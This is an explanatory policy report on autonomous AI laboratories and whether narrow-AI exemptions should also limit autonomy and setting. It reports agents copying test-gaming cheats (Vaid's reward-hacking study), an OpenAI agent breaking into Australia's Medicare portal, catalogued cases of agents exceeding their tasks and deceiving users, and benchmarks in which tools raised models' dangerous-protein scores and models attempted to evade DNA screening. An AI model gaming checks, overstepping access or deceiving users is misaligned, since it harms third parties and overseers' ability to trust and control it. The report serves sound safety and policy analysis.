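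The correction changes little in the account of what the robots did. The dispute was about the fourth step of the cycle, in which software interprets a measurement. In a closed loop, that interpretation determines the next action. If the A-Lab's software misidentified a product as the target compound, the lab would stop trying to make that compound. This does little harm with stable oxides and phosphates. In a laboratory with more hazardous products, a similar error could lead to a night of experiments based on a false result.

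### The A-Lab today

The A-Lab runs at night with nobody in the room. *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments. If a rack jams or a powder runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and checks the laboratory's cameras. The student's role is to fix faults, so an experiment that runs smoothly would not trigger an alert, whatever it was making.

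"Autonomous" can refer to different arrangements even within this one laboratory. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,035 reactions that the A-Lab carried out autonomously. That is the number of possible pairs among the 46 ingredients used (46 × 45 ÷ 2), and a formula based on melting points set each temperature. The robots did a lot of work, but no model had to choose the next experiment. Human experts checked every analysis afterwards.

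A newer line at the A-Lab lets a general model choose experiments. The line operates inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen, so it can handle materials that air would spoil. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used it in a 53-day search for lithium compounds that conduct ions well enough for solid-state batteries. Researchers designed the first 77 samples and 12 later ones, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the other 263.

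One agent looked for odd results and designed experiments to explain them, and could set the composition and the temperature. Another looked for trends across many samples and could set only the composition. Software checked every design against feasibility and safety rules that people had written, and the robots made whatever passed. One of the agents' first 75 samples met the team's standard for purity and conductivity, and four of the last 75 did, a small improvement in absolute terms.

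In each cycle, people also sealed the powders under film and loaded them into the X-ray machine, because full automation would have cost more and made the equipment less flexible. Someone who sealed the samples would satisfy a rule that merely required a person "in the loop", even if they had no say in what the laboratory made.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

In a larger experiment, GPT-5 was in charge of designing mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without growing living cells, by combining DNA with the contents of broken-up cells and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, provided a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet.

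OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (5 February 2026) reports six rounds of experiments covering more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and a 40% reduction in the cost of making a protein. The two companies' preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues, attributes 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the six rounds and gives the higher figures as totals for the project.

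A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells. GPT-5 designed each plate to hold four copies each of 78 mixtures, with the remaining wells used for controls and reference samples. A validation program checked that the ingredients were in stock, the volumes were allowed and the layout was correct. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail this check.

Ginkgo's software converted the accepted designs into robot instructions. The robots filled the wells and usually incubated them for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure each well's yield from its brightness. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed the next batch.

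The companies changed the conditions as they went along. Smith and colleagues number the rounds from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | What GPT-5 had to work with | Selection among valid designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Its own knowledge, with no earlier results | Scores from another language model |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 | Scores from another language model |
| 2 | 64 | Some extra ingredients that it had suggested | Scores from another language model |
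| 3 | 48 | A computer, internet access, a rival group's paper and more detailed data | Random |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same as in round 3 | Random |
| 5 | 128 | Much the same as in round 3 | Scores against a rubric written by experts |

The best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 27% more of it. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory held that record, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". The result may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve others, only six appeared in amounts large enough to detect with a standard laboratory test.

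The experiment depended on human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the cell extract and chemical stocks, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored them remotely. When results varied too much in round 0, the staff reformulated some of the stocks. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, when suppliers sold them, and tested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes. OpenAI acknowledges that improving the protocols and handling the chemicals required human oversight.

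Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed buffer volume to make room for more ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it made an arithmetic error in its code when converting units of volume, so every well contained only two sugars. Neither mistake was dangerous, and the first led the team to add a rule to the validation program.

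### What robots, code and other agents add

Connecting a model to robots gives its output physical effects. The robots can heat a furnace to the temperature the model recommends, or mix the ingredients it lists into a liquid that someone will have to dispose of. The equipment also limits what can happen, however bad the model's advice is. For example, the A-Lab of 2023 could mix and bake powders but could not grow bacteria.

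This limit can change. In October 2026, *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, described a system that works out which capabilities a laboratory lacks for a given experiment and then develops them. It plans the layout, simulates the equipment and teaches robots new skills, practising them in the simulation before trying them on real machines. The researchers demonstrated it by making quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, in a process with 19 robotic stages. They set the goals and approved the plans, but a laboratory like this might still gain the ability to do another kind of chemistry after an inspector had certified it for one.

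Code execution lets a model combine operations in ways nobody listed beforehand, instead of choosing only from the options on a form. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) cites a language model that wrote its own scripts to control laboratory instruments from plain-language requests. If the computer is online, the program may be able to reach other machines. The A-Lab's builders guarded against this in 2023 by giving only the control computer internet access and keeping the instruments on an isolated network.

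The Ginkgo experiment shows that code execution is valuable but that its value is hard to measure. Costs fell sharply in round 3, when GPT-5 got a computer and internet access, but the team had also improved the DNA and the cell extract and supplied the rival group's paper, so nobody can tell how much the tools contributed. The same access also allowed the unit error, which GPT-5 could not have made in that form without writing code.

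Many narrow models cannot use code execution directly. A model that outputs only crystal structures cannot write a script, however powerful the computer it runs on. It benefits from code execution when an orchestrator writes the script and gives the model its inputs.

Other agents can supply such missing skills. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a laboratory team in which one agent reads the literature and forms hypotheses, another plans the experiment and a third runs the robots and analyses the results. It presents the A-Lab as an example, although Szymanski and colleagues describe a set of predictive models and a planning algorithm. In either design, the combined parts can do work that no single part could do.

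An agent can also take over reviewing another agent's work. In the first three Ginkgo rounds, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and criticised GPT-5's designs before the team chose which to run. Smith and colleagues could not establish that designs with higher scores were better, as some of the best mixtures came from plates with low scores.

### Where the narrowness sits

These laboratories combine narrow and general parts in different ways, and a domain test may give a different answer for each.

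| Assembly | Example | Where the narrowness sits | What could widen it without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow models driving robots | The A-Lab in 2023 | In both the models and the equipment | Putting a general model in charge of the same robots |
| A general model confined to a narrow laboratory | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | In the equipment, ingredients and validation rules | New ingredients, new instruments or internet access |
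| A narrow model called by a general orchestrator | A general agent that uses an enzyme model | Only in the model that the agent calls | Any other tool the agent gains |

Narrow models that drive robots fit the usual idea of narrow AI well. If the recipe model fails, no other part of the system can write to a supplier or look for a workaround.

GPT-5 is a general-purpose model, but at Ginkgo it could act on the physical world only by submitting valid plate designs. Smith and colleagues deliberately kept it from writing the robot protocols. These restrictions did not narrow its knowledge. At the A-Lab, Fei and colleagues found that about a fifth of the claims in their agents' justifications drew on the wider scientific literature and not just on the campaign's own data. A company might reasonably call such a system a protein laboratory or a battery laboratory. An exemption that accepted this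 description would depend on the validation program and the laboratory's stock of materials, which staff can alter without changing the model.

When a general agent calls the enzyme model, an official can learn very little about the agent from the model's certificate.

A laboratory can move from one arrangement to another without new robots. In 2023, the A-Lab's control software already accepted jobs from either people or decision-making programs. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, observe that self-driving laboratories typically rely on an optimiser, a mathematical procedure that searches for the best value of a few measured quantities. They replace the optimiser with language-model agents, which keep a written hypothesis about how the process works and test it by running some experiments that they predict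 will fail. An optimiser has no such hypothesis to test, so replacing it can change which experiments a laboratory runs even if its subject and equipment stay the same.

These arrangements can overlap. Late in the A-Lab's lithium campaign, a narrow optimiser proposed 40 compositions at a time, and GPT-5 chose among them and sometimes altered them slightly. A general model was therefore directing a narrow one in a laboratory that could make only certain powders. If an official asked whether "the AI" was narrow, the answer would depend on which part the company described.

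### What counts as human approval

A drafter might try to solve these problems by requiring human approval before a system acts. The Ginkgo figures show how much this leaves open. On OpenAI's totals, a person could have approved the work in any of three units:

| Unit of approval | Number of decisions | Average mixtures per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 6 | 6,000 |
| Plate | 580 | 62 |
| Mixture | 36,000 | 1 |

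Using the preprint's lower totals for the six rounds, 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, would make little difference to the comparison. At one minute each, approving 36,000 mixtures would take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. The project lasted six months, so one employee could have done it, though few people would stay attentive for long. Approving plates instead, at five minutes each, would take about 48 hours. Approving each of the six rounds once could be done in an afternoon, but each approval would cover thousands of mixtures that the approver had probably not read.

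Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone approving individual plates. In rounds 3 and 4, random selection was the only step left after a design passed validation. Between rounds, people added ingredients and gave GPT-5 a computer and internet access. These decisions changed what the system could do, so approving each round was a sensible way to control its tools, but it would have been a poor way to catch a bad mixture.

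Someone reviewing individual plates would have had a good chance of noticing one that contained only sugars. The incorrect buffer volume would have been easier to miss, and a program can consistently check every plate against a volume limit. But a program catches only the errors that someone has written a rule for, and the original rules missed both flawed plates.

A person can also approve a set of limits in advance. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), an agent chooses which chemical samples to measure within limits that people have set for the whole campaign. Any operation that changes the state of the laboratory needs authorisation. In a simulation based on earlier data, the agent reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It identified that sample in every campaign that allowed at least eight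 measurements. A person who approved a budget of eight would have left the choice of samples to the agent.

Public descriptions often don't specify which decisions a person approves. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report from October 2026, describes a Google system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and revises its designs. According to the headline, AI agents completed the closed loop autonomously, but the article adds that researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. Both could be accurate if the researchers review a batch and the system makes the choices within it. An exemption that requires human approval therefore has to state whether a person must approve each experiment, each batch or only the limits of the campaign.

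## How much do tools and other agents change what a system does?

The surest way to measure what a tool adds is to give one model the same task with and without it. Working laboratories rarely do this. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 got access to a computer at about the same time as better materials, so their effects are hard to separate. Biosecurity researchers, who study how to prevent the misuse of biology, have come closer to a controlled comparison because they want to know how much tools would help someone misuse a general model.

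### Specialised biological tools

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models from eight developers. Each model had to propose small changes to proteins in 30 scenarios where a successful change would be dangerous. The researchers could check most of the proposals without making the proteins, by looking them up in existing laboratory measurements of 187,695 such changes. The models never saw these measurements.

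A proposal scores 0 if it is as dangerous as the average measured change in its scenario, and 1 if it is one standard deviation above that average. Each model first made proposals from its own knowledge. It then had up to four rounds in which to choose from six tools, read their output and revise its list. Several of the tools are narrow AI models that predict one property of a protein, so the benchmark directly tests a general agent that calls narrow models.

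| Stage | Pooled risk score | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge only | 0.359 | |
| One round with tools | 0.407 | +0.048 |
| Up to four rounds with tools | 0.475 | +0.068 |

The total gain of 0.116, from 0.359 to 0.475, is modest. If the measurements followed a bell curve, a proposal with the lower score would be more dangerous than about 64% of the measured changes, and the gain would raise that to about 68%. The share of proposals in the most dangerous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random picks would put 10% there, so the models' own knowledge contributed much more than the tools did.

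Results varied widely around the average. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Terra's proposals outranked 11.7% of the measured changes before it used the tools and 98.9% afterwards. With tools, Claude Opus 5's overall score rose by only 0.004, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell by 0.012 and GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by 0.001. Claude Fable 5 had the largest gain, 0.47, but it refused 87 of its 90 requests, so that figure comes from only a few answers.

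Weaker models tended to gain more from tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 0.276 and gained 0.207, and Gemini 3.8 Flash started at 0.269 and gained 0.195. Across all 15 models, the correlation between starting score and gain was −0.42. Wang and colleagues think the tools pull every model towards the same ceiling, which depends on how informative the tools are. But with so few models, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in eight. A model that scores low through bad luck will also tend to do better on its next attempt, whatever tools it has. If the pattern is real, a regulator who tested models without tools would underestimate the weaker ones most.

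In one scenario, tool access improved results on average even though the tools gave poor guidance on the property the models were trying to change. The average change across the eleven models that answered was about +0.22, nearly twice the gain for the benchmark as a whole. Seven models improved and four got worse, two of them by about 0.2. Wang and colleagues report that some models trusted the tools and spoiled their own proposals. Each model submitted at most nine final proposals in that scenario, so chance could account for much of these results. One tool's readings also ran almost opposite to the laboratory results, so a model that noticed this could still have used them.

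Some of the improvement may have come from the extra rounds, in which a model could reconsider its answer. Wang and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of the tools by giving models the same number of rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to use. An official who wants to know what a deployed agent can do may not need the distinction, since the agent will usually have both tools and extra rounds. The distinction matters more to an official deciding whether to remove a particular tool.

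The benchmark may also understate what the models can do, because the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort wherever the developer allowed it. But a high score is still far from a working weapon. The test covers only single changes to a protein, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about how those changes would behave in a living organism.

### Code for laboratory robots

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, evading suppliers' screening of DNA orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. The models could run programs, and for the robot task they could also search the web and try their code in a simulator. Each model attempted each task ten times.

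For comparison, the researchers paid biologists with a doctorate or similar experience $200 for each task they finished. The biologists had to know how to program and could not use AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 for designing DNA, 0.22 for the screening task and 0.20 for the robot code. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the DNA perfectly in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did the same with the robot code.

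Liu and colleagues report that every agent outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so the results don't show how well they can do it. The experts were limited to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total, which suggests that most of them used nearly all their time and might have done better with more.

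The comparison with experts shows what a model can do with tools, but not how much the tools contributed. Without a simulator, a model can still write robot code, but it can't test whether the code runs.

A further experiment, on a real robot, gives some idea of how much this feedback helps. A human assistant sent OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the equipment and told it which wells held the ingredients. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the robot's script. If the robot's software rejected it, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one attempt. All three runs produced DNA with the right sequence.

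The success rate was higher than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas the human assistant kept sending errors back to it until none remained. The assistant never edited a script, so they mainly helped by passing on information that made the system work better.

AI still helps people less with physical work than with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised study of 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. It also describes a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Robots could narrow this difference by supplying some of the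 manual skill that novices lack. The successful robot runs suggest this is possible, although someone had already set up the machine and its ingredients.

### Other agents

Agents that share a project often read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether this spreads cheating, using 17 experiments on six commercial models, with 20,111 agents in total. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

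Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Under the instructions, the agent was not allowed to write code to get round a test, and had to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by detecting that test's input and returning the wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing grade.

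In most experiments, Vaid used GPT-5.6 Luna and varied what it could see:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem, with no teammates | 7% |
| An empty team record, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that had been accepted until an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
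| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% comes from live teams and probably overstates the effect. Some problems are easier to cheat on than others, and agents who saw a cheat were more likely to be working on one of those. Vaid avoided this bias in another experiment by writing the team record in advance. One accepted cheat in the record still had a large effect. GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time with it and 9% without it, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate more than doubled to 96%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. The models and their instructions about cheating stayed the same throughout.

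The sentence about acceptance had a strong effect by itself. Among agents that worked alone and read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. Inspectors could therefore get very different results depending on which set of instructions they used to test the model.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows an agent a method that works. Both probably contribute, since the label changed the rate of copying considerably but many agents copied even a rejected cheat. Even if a reviewer catches every violation, cheating will still spread if other agents can read the rejected work.

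A warning from an honest agent helped most if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. In another test, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents after Vaid planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

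The cheating habit did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy the cheat when it could see that one had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models copy more may depend on the setting or the model version.

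All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A laboratory equivalent of the faulty test is a measurement that software misreads, as happened at the A-Lab. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents are good at finding flaws that earn them a reward without achieving the real aim. It recommends using simulations to filter ideas before a physical test, but not to replace the test. Vaid's experiments don't show whether agents would copy a colleague's misleading laboratory result as readily as they copy bad code.

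### Network access and the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent without the safeguards typical of public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency. It obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

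The government did not find out for almost three months. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
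| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement appears in the Australian press | 97 |

According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Richard Marles, then acting Prime Minister, called the impact "relatively minor". According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and the system was not "in any way compromised". OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had also read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file there, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or deleted anything.

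The agent could not have entered the portal without network access. Its topic, medical spending, was narrow, but that did not prevent the attack, and the agent was still working on the topic when it broke in. An official who read a description of its assignment would have had no reason to expect it to attack a government server.

The breach shows that such an agent can do this, but not how often this happens. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so even a long list of incidents might be a tiny fraction of them. The agent also lacked safeguards that a commercial product would normally have, so the case is a poor guide to how customers' agents behave.

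Other incidents leave the same uncertainty. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more that involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company classed two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it. Such lists include only failures that somebody noticed, so they omit uneventful runs and undetected failures.

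An agent can do damage without reaching another organisation's server. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites one that had remote access to its user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable.

### Narrow models without a general agent

Nearly all this evidence concerns general models. It applies directly to a narrow model that a general agent calls, such as the enzyme model once its web form is open to other programs, but only indirectly to a narrow model that runs by itself. A Bayesian optimiser, for example, estimates which experiment looks most promising and updates its estimate after each result. If it controls a furnace, it can adjust the temperature and any other settings its engineers have given it, but it can't copy a colleague's code or look for another website when the first one blocks it.

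The A-Lab's 2023 campaign gives a rough measure of this effect for narrow models. The closed loop increased the number of compounds the lab made by a fifth, from 30 to 36. This was not a controlled comparison, because the loop's algorithm worked only on compounds that recipes from the literature had failed to make. These figures also measure how much the loop helped the lab succeed, not how much danger it added.

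For a narrow model, that danger may not show up in a benchmark. DRYLAB-Bench scores the quality of a model's proposals. If a company connects its enzyme model to robots but never lets it learn from the results, the proposals will be as good as before, so the model's score won't change. But the robots now make the proteins, perhaps at night with nobody in the room. A test of this change would have to record what the equipment produced and who could have stopped it.

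Vaid's finding about accepted work suggests checking results before they enter a shared record. This also makes sense for an optimiser, because a false measurement can mislead it even though the optimiser itself doesn't cheat.

People can redirect a narrow model without giving it any tools. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers changed the objective of a drug-discovery model and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. The model worked on chemistry before and after the change, so a domain test would have classified it the same way both times. But people chose the new objective, and the model produced only a list, so the case is good evidence that a narrow model can be dangerous but little evidence of what happens when one acts unsupervised.

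The distinction between a narrow model that runs alone and one that a general agent calls may be hard to maintain. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Anyone who downloads such a tool can connect it to an agent without telling its developer. Tomašev and colleagues describe a wider shift in scientific AI from individual systems that perform narrow tasks to groups of agents that manage whole research projects. A developer might therefore obtain an exemption for a model that runs alone, and someone else might then use a general agent to control it.

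## Should an exemption limit autonomy and setting as well as domain?

The answer depends on the purpose of the exemption. One purpose is to keep the ban effective by preventing anyone from using a permitted system to reach superintelligence. Another is to stop permitted systems from hurting people. An AI-run battery laboratory that releases toxic gas at night endangers its neighbours but brings superintelligence no closer. A program that tunes the training of other AI models is unlikely to injure anyone, but it could help someone build superintelligence.

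A drafter can leave the second purpose to other laws where they exist, as the draft treaty does for cars. But the exemption may be the only text that covers a robotic laboratory.

There are four main views on what an exemption should limit. Some people think narrowness is enough, while others think the risk comes from a combination of properties. A third group would limit agency, and a fourth would rely on computation limits. Each view is more convincing for one purpose than for another.

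### Is narrowness enough?

A system that knows only one subject cannot take over, however freely it acts. To gain power over people, it would have to understand computer security, money and persuasion, and an enzyme model has learned about none of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) provide some theory for this view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three pillars: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions a system can take) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. Training a model on a single domain restricts its intelligence in this sense.

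Narrow systems are also more predictable. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares them to ordinary software. A chess program may find a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess.

Bengio and colleagues say people might safely operate narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, if limits on capability make the risk of losing control small enough, but they warn that several narrow systems could collude. They suggest also confining such an agent's actions to its speciality, for example to driving the car or running the drug-discovery robots. Collusion seems to require some understanding of the other party, and a model that outputs only proteins has no obvious way to reach an agreement with one that outputs only crystal structures. That reasoning doesn't seem to apply to a general model confined to a narrow laboratory, like GPT-5 at Ginkgo.

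Narrowness may also be hard to preserve. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally one task, yet a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough. He adds that developers who push one of intelligence, generality or autonomy very hard tend to increase the other two.

Narrowness protects fairly well against superintelligence but does little to prevent ordinary harm, because a narrow model can be expert in something dangerous. Aguirre generally wants lighter rules for narrow systems, but he would probably put an expert virology model under stricter ones, even if it took no actions.

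### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks the gravest danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). When he wrote in March 2025, he thought only humans had all three. He suggests reading AGI, which usually stands for artificial general intelligence, as autonomous general intelligence.

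Aguirre wants developers to build "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that may be powerful but that people can control. The least troubling of these have only one of the three properties of autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties have more uses and carry more risk. Aguirre says people must stay closely involved in a tool's important decisions, and any autonomy it has must come with a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical industries.

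He bases his proposed tiers of regulation on the same three properties. The upper tiers require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
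| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

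The enzyme model would move up these tiers as its setup changed. Assuming it matches human experts, it is strong only in intelligence when people use it through a web form, and belongs in RT-1. If it runs in a closed loop with robots, it is also strong in autonomy and belongs in RT-2, so the company would need an approved safety case. If a highly capable general agent calls it, the combined system is strong in all three and belongs in RT-3. The pre-training requirements are less useful here, because the company may not decide to buy robots until after it has trained the model.

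Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. An engineer who already has the robots may need only an afternoon to connect the model to them, so even the web-form version might count as autonomous. That reading would stop a company from certifying the harmless version and upgrading it later. But it would also put many useful scientific models in RT-2 from the start, and a company would gain nothing by keeping a person in charge.

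Aguirre would also impose strict liability on anyone who built or operated a system strong in all three properties, so they would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbour by showing that the system is weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, or that it uses little computation. Any one of these would be enough. The developer of a self-driving car would avoid strict liability because the system is narrow, but existing regulation would still apply.

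The robotic enzyme laboratory would also escape the extra liability, but it would still need a safety case under RT-2. For Aguirre, then, being narrow protects a system from extra liability but is not enough to permit its deployment. His definition of narrow requires both the tasks and the operations to be fixed and limited, so a laboratory that kept adding instruments might lose its safe harbour.

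One objection is that the tiers classify systems by their properties instead of by the hazards of their work. A robot that mixes paint and one that grows viruses could both be strong in autonomy and intelligence, which would put them in the same tier. Aguirre's scheme can handle this, because RT-2 requires a safety case that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, and that case would need far more evidence for the virus robot. The objection is stronger for the lower tiers. A clumsy system that runs a furnace unattended is strong only in autonomy, so it belongs in RT-1, where a safety case is optional. A more competent system running the same furnace would face stricter rules, though it would probably be safer.

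### A scientist that does not act

Bengio and colleagues would prefer to remove agency at the design stage. They propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions by combining the theories' predictions. If D is the data, X a question, Y a possible answer and T a theory, it tries to estimate

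P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over all the theories. A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely, and its weight falls exponentially with the number of bits it takes to state.

Suppose two equally simple theories explain a new powder equally well. One gives a 90% chance that heating the powder to 900°C will release toxic gas, and the other gives a 0% chance. The inference machine should report 45%. A conventionally trained model might settle on the second theory and report that the experiment is safe. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that would block any action by another system if the probability of harm exceeded a chosen threshold.

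Each question has only one correct probability, so an ideal Scientist AI has no freedom to choose an answer because of its effects. It also has no lasting goals. A real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues treat these errors as an important part of their research plan. Such a system could still help a laboratory a good deal, since scientists could use its probabilities to choose the most informative experiment and then run it themselves.

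Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer with other software and feeding back the results. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers, but they say technical measures can't remove the risk without laws and treaties. An exemption therefore needs a rule about what people may connect a system to, even if the system is passive by design.

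### The case against full autonomy

Other researchers would prohibit the highest level of autonomy without restricting how models are designed. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues against developing systems that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. At lower levels of autonomy, a model may choose which tool to call, what to enter into it and whether to continue, but the developer controls the code it can use and can, for instance, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes new programs can create security holes the developer did not foresee.

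The paper finds no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy and favors semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the mistake.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level scale of autonomy. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people have set, one at the second adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They oppose third-level systems that lack responsible human oversight, but not autonomy as such. They consider lethal weapons an existential threat even at the second level if nobody oversees them.

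Neither rule would necessarily stop the battery laboratory from running its furnace overnight. Its model chooses experiments but writes no code, and people set its objective. These rules are better suited to preventing superintelligence, where the fear is that a system will change its aims or escape its constraints. To prevent accidents, a drafter would need a limit that applies at lower levels of autonomy when the equipment is dangerous, much as Adewumi and colleagues treat weapons.

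### Would tools remain tools?

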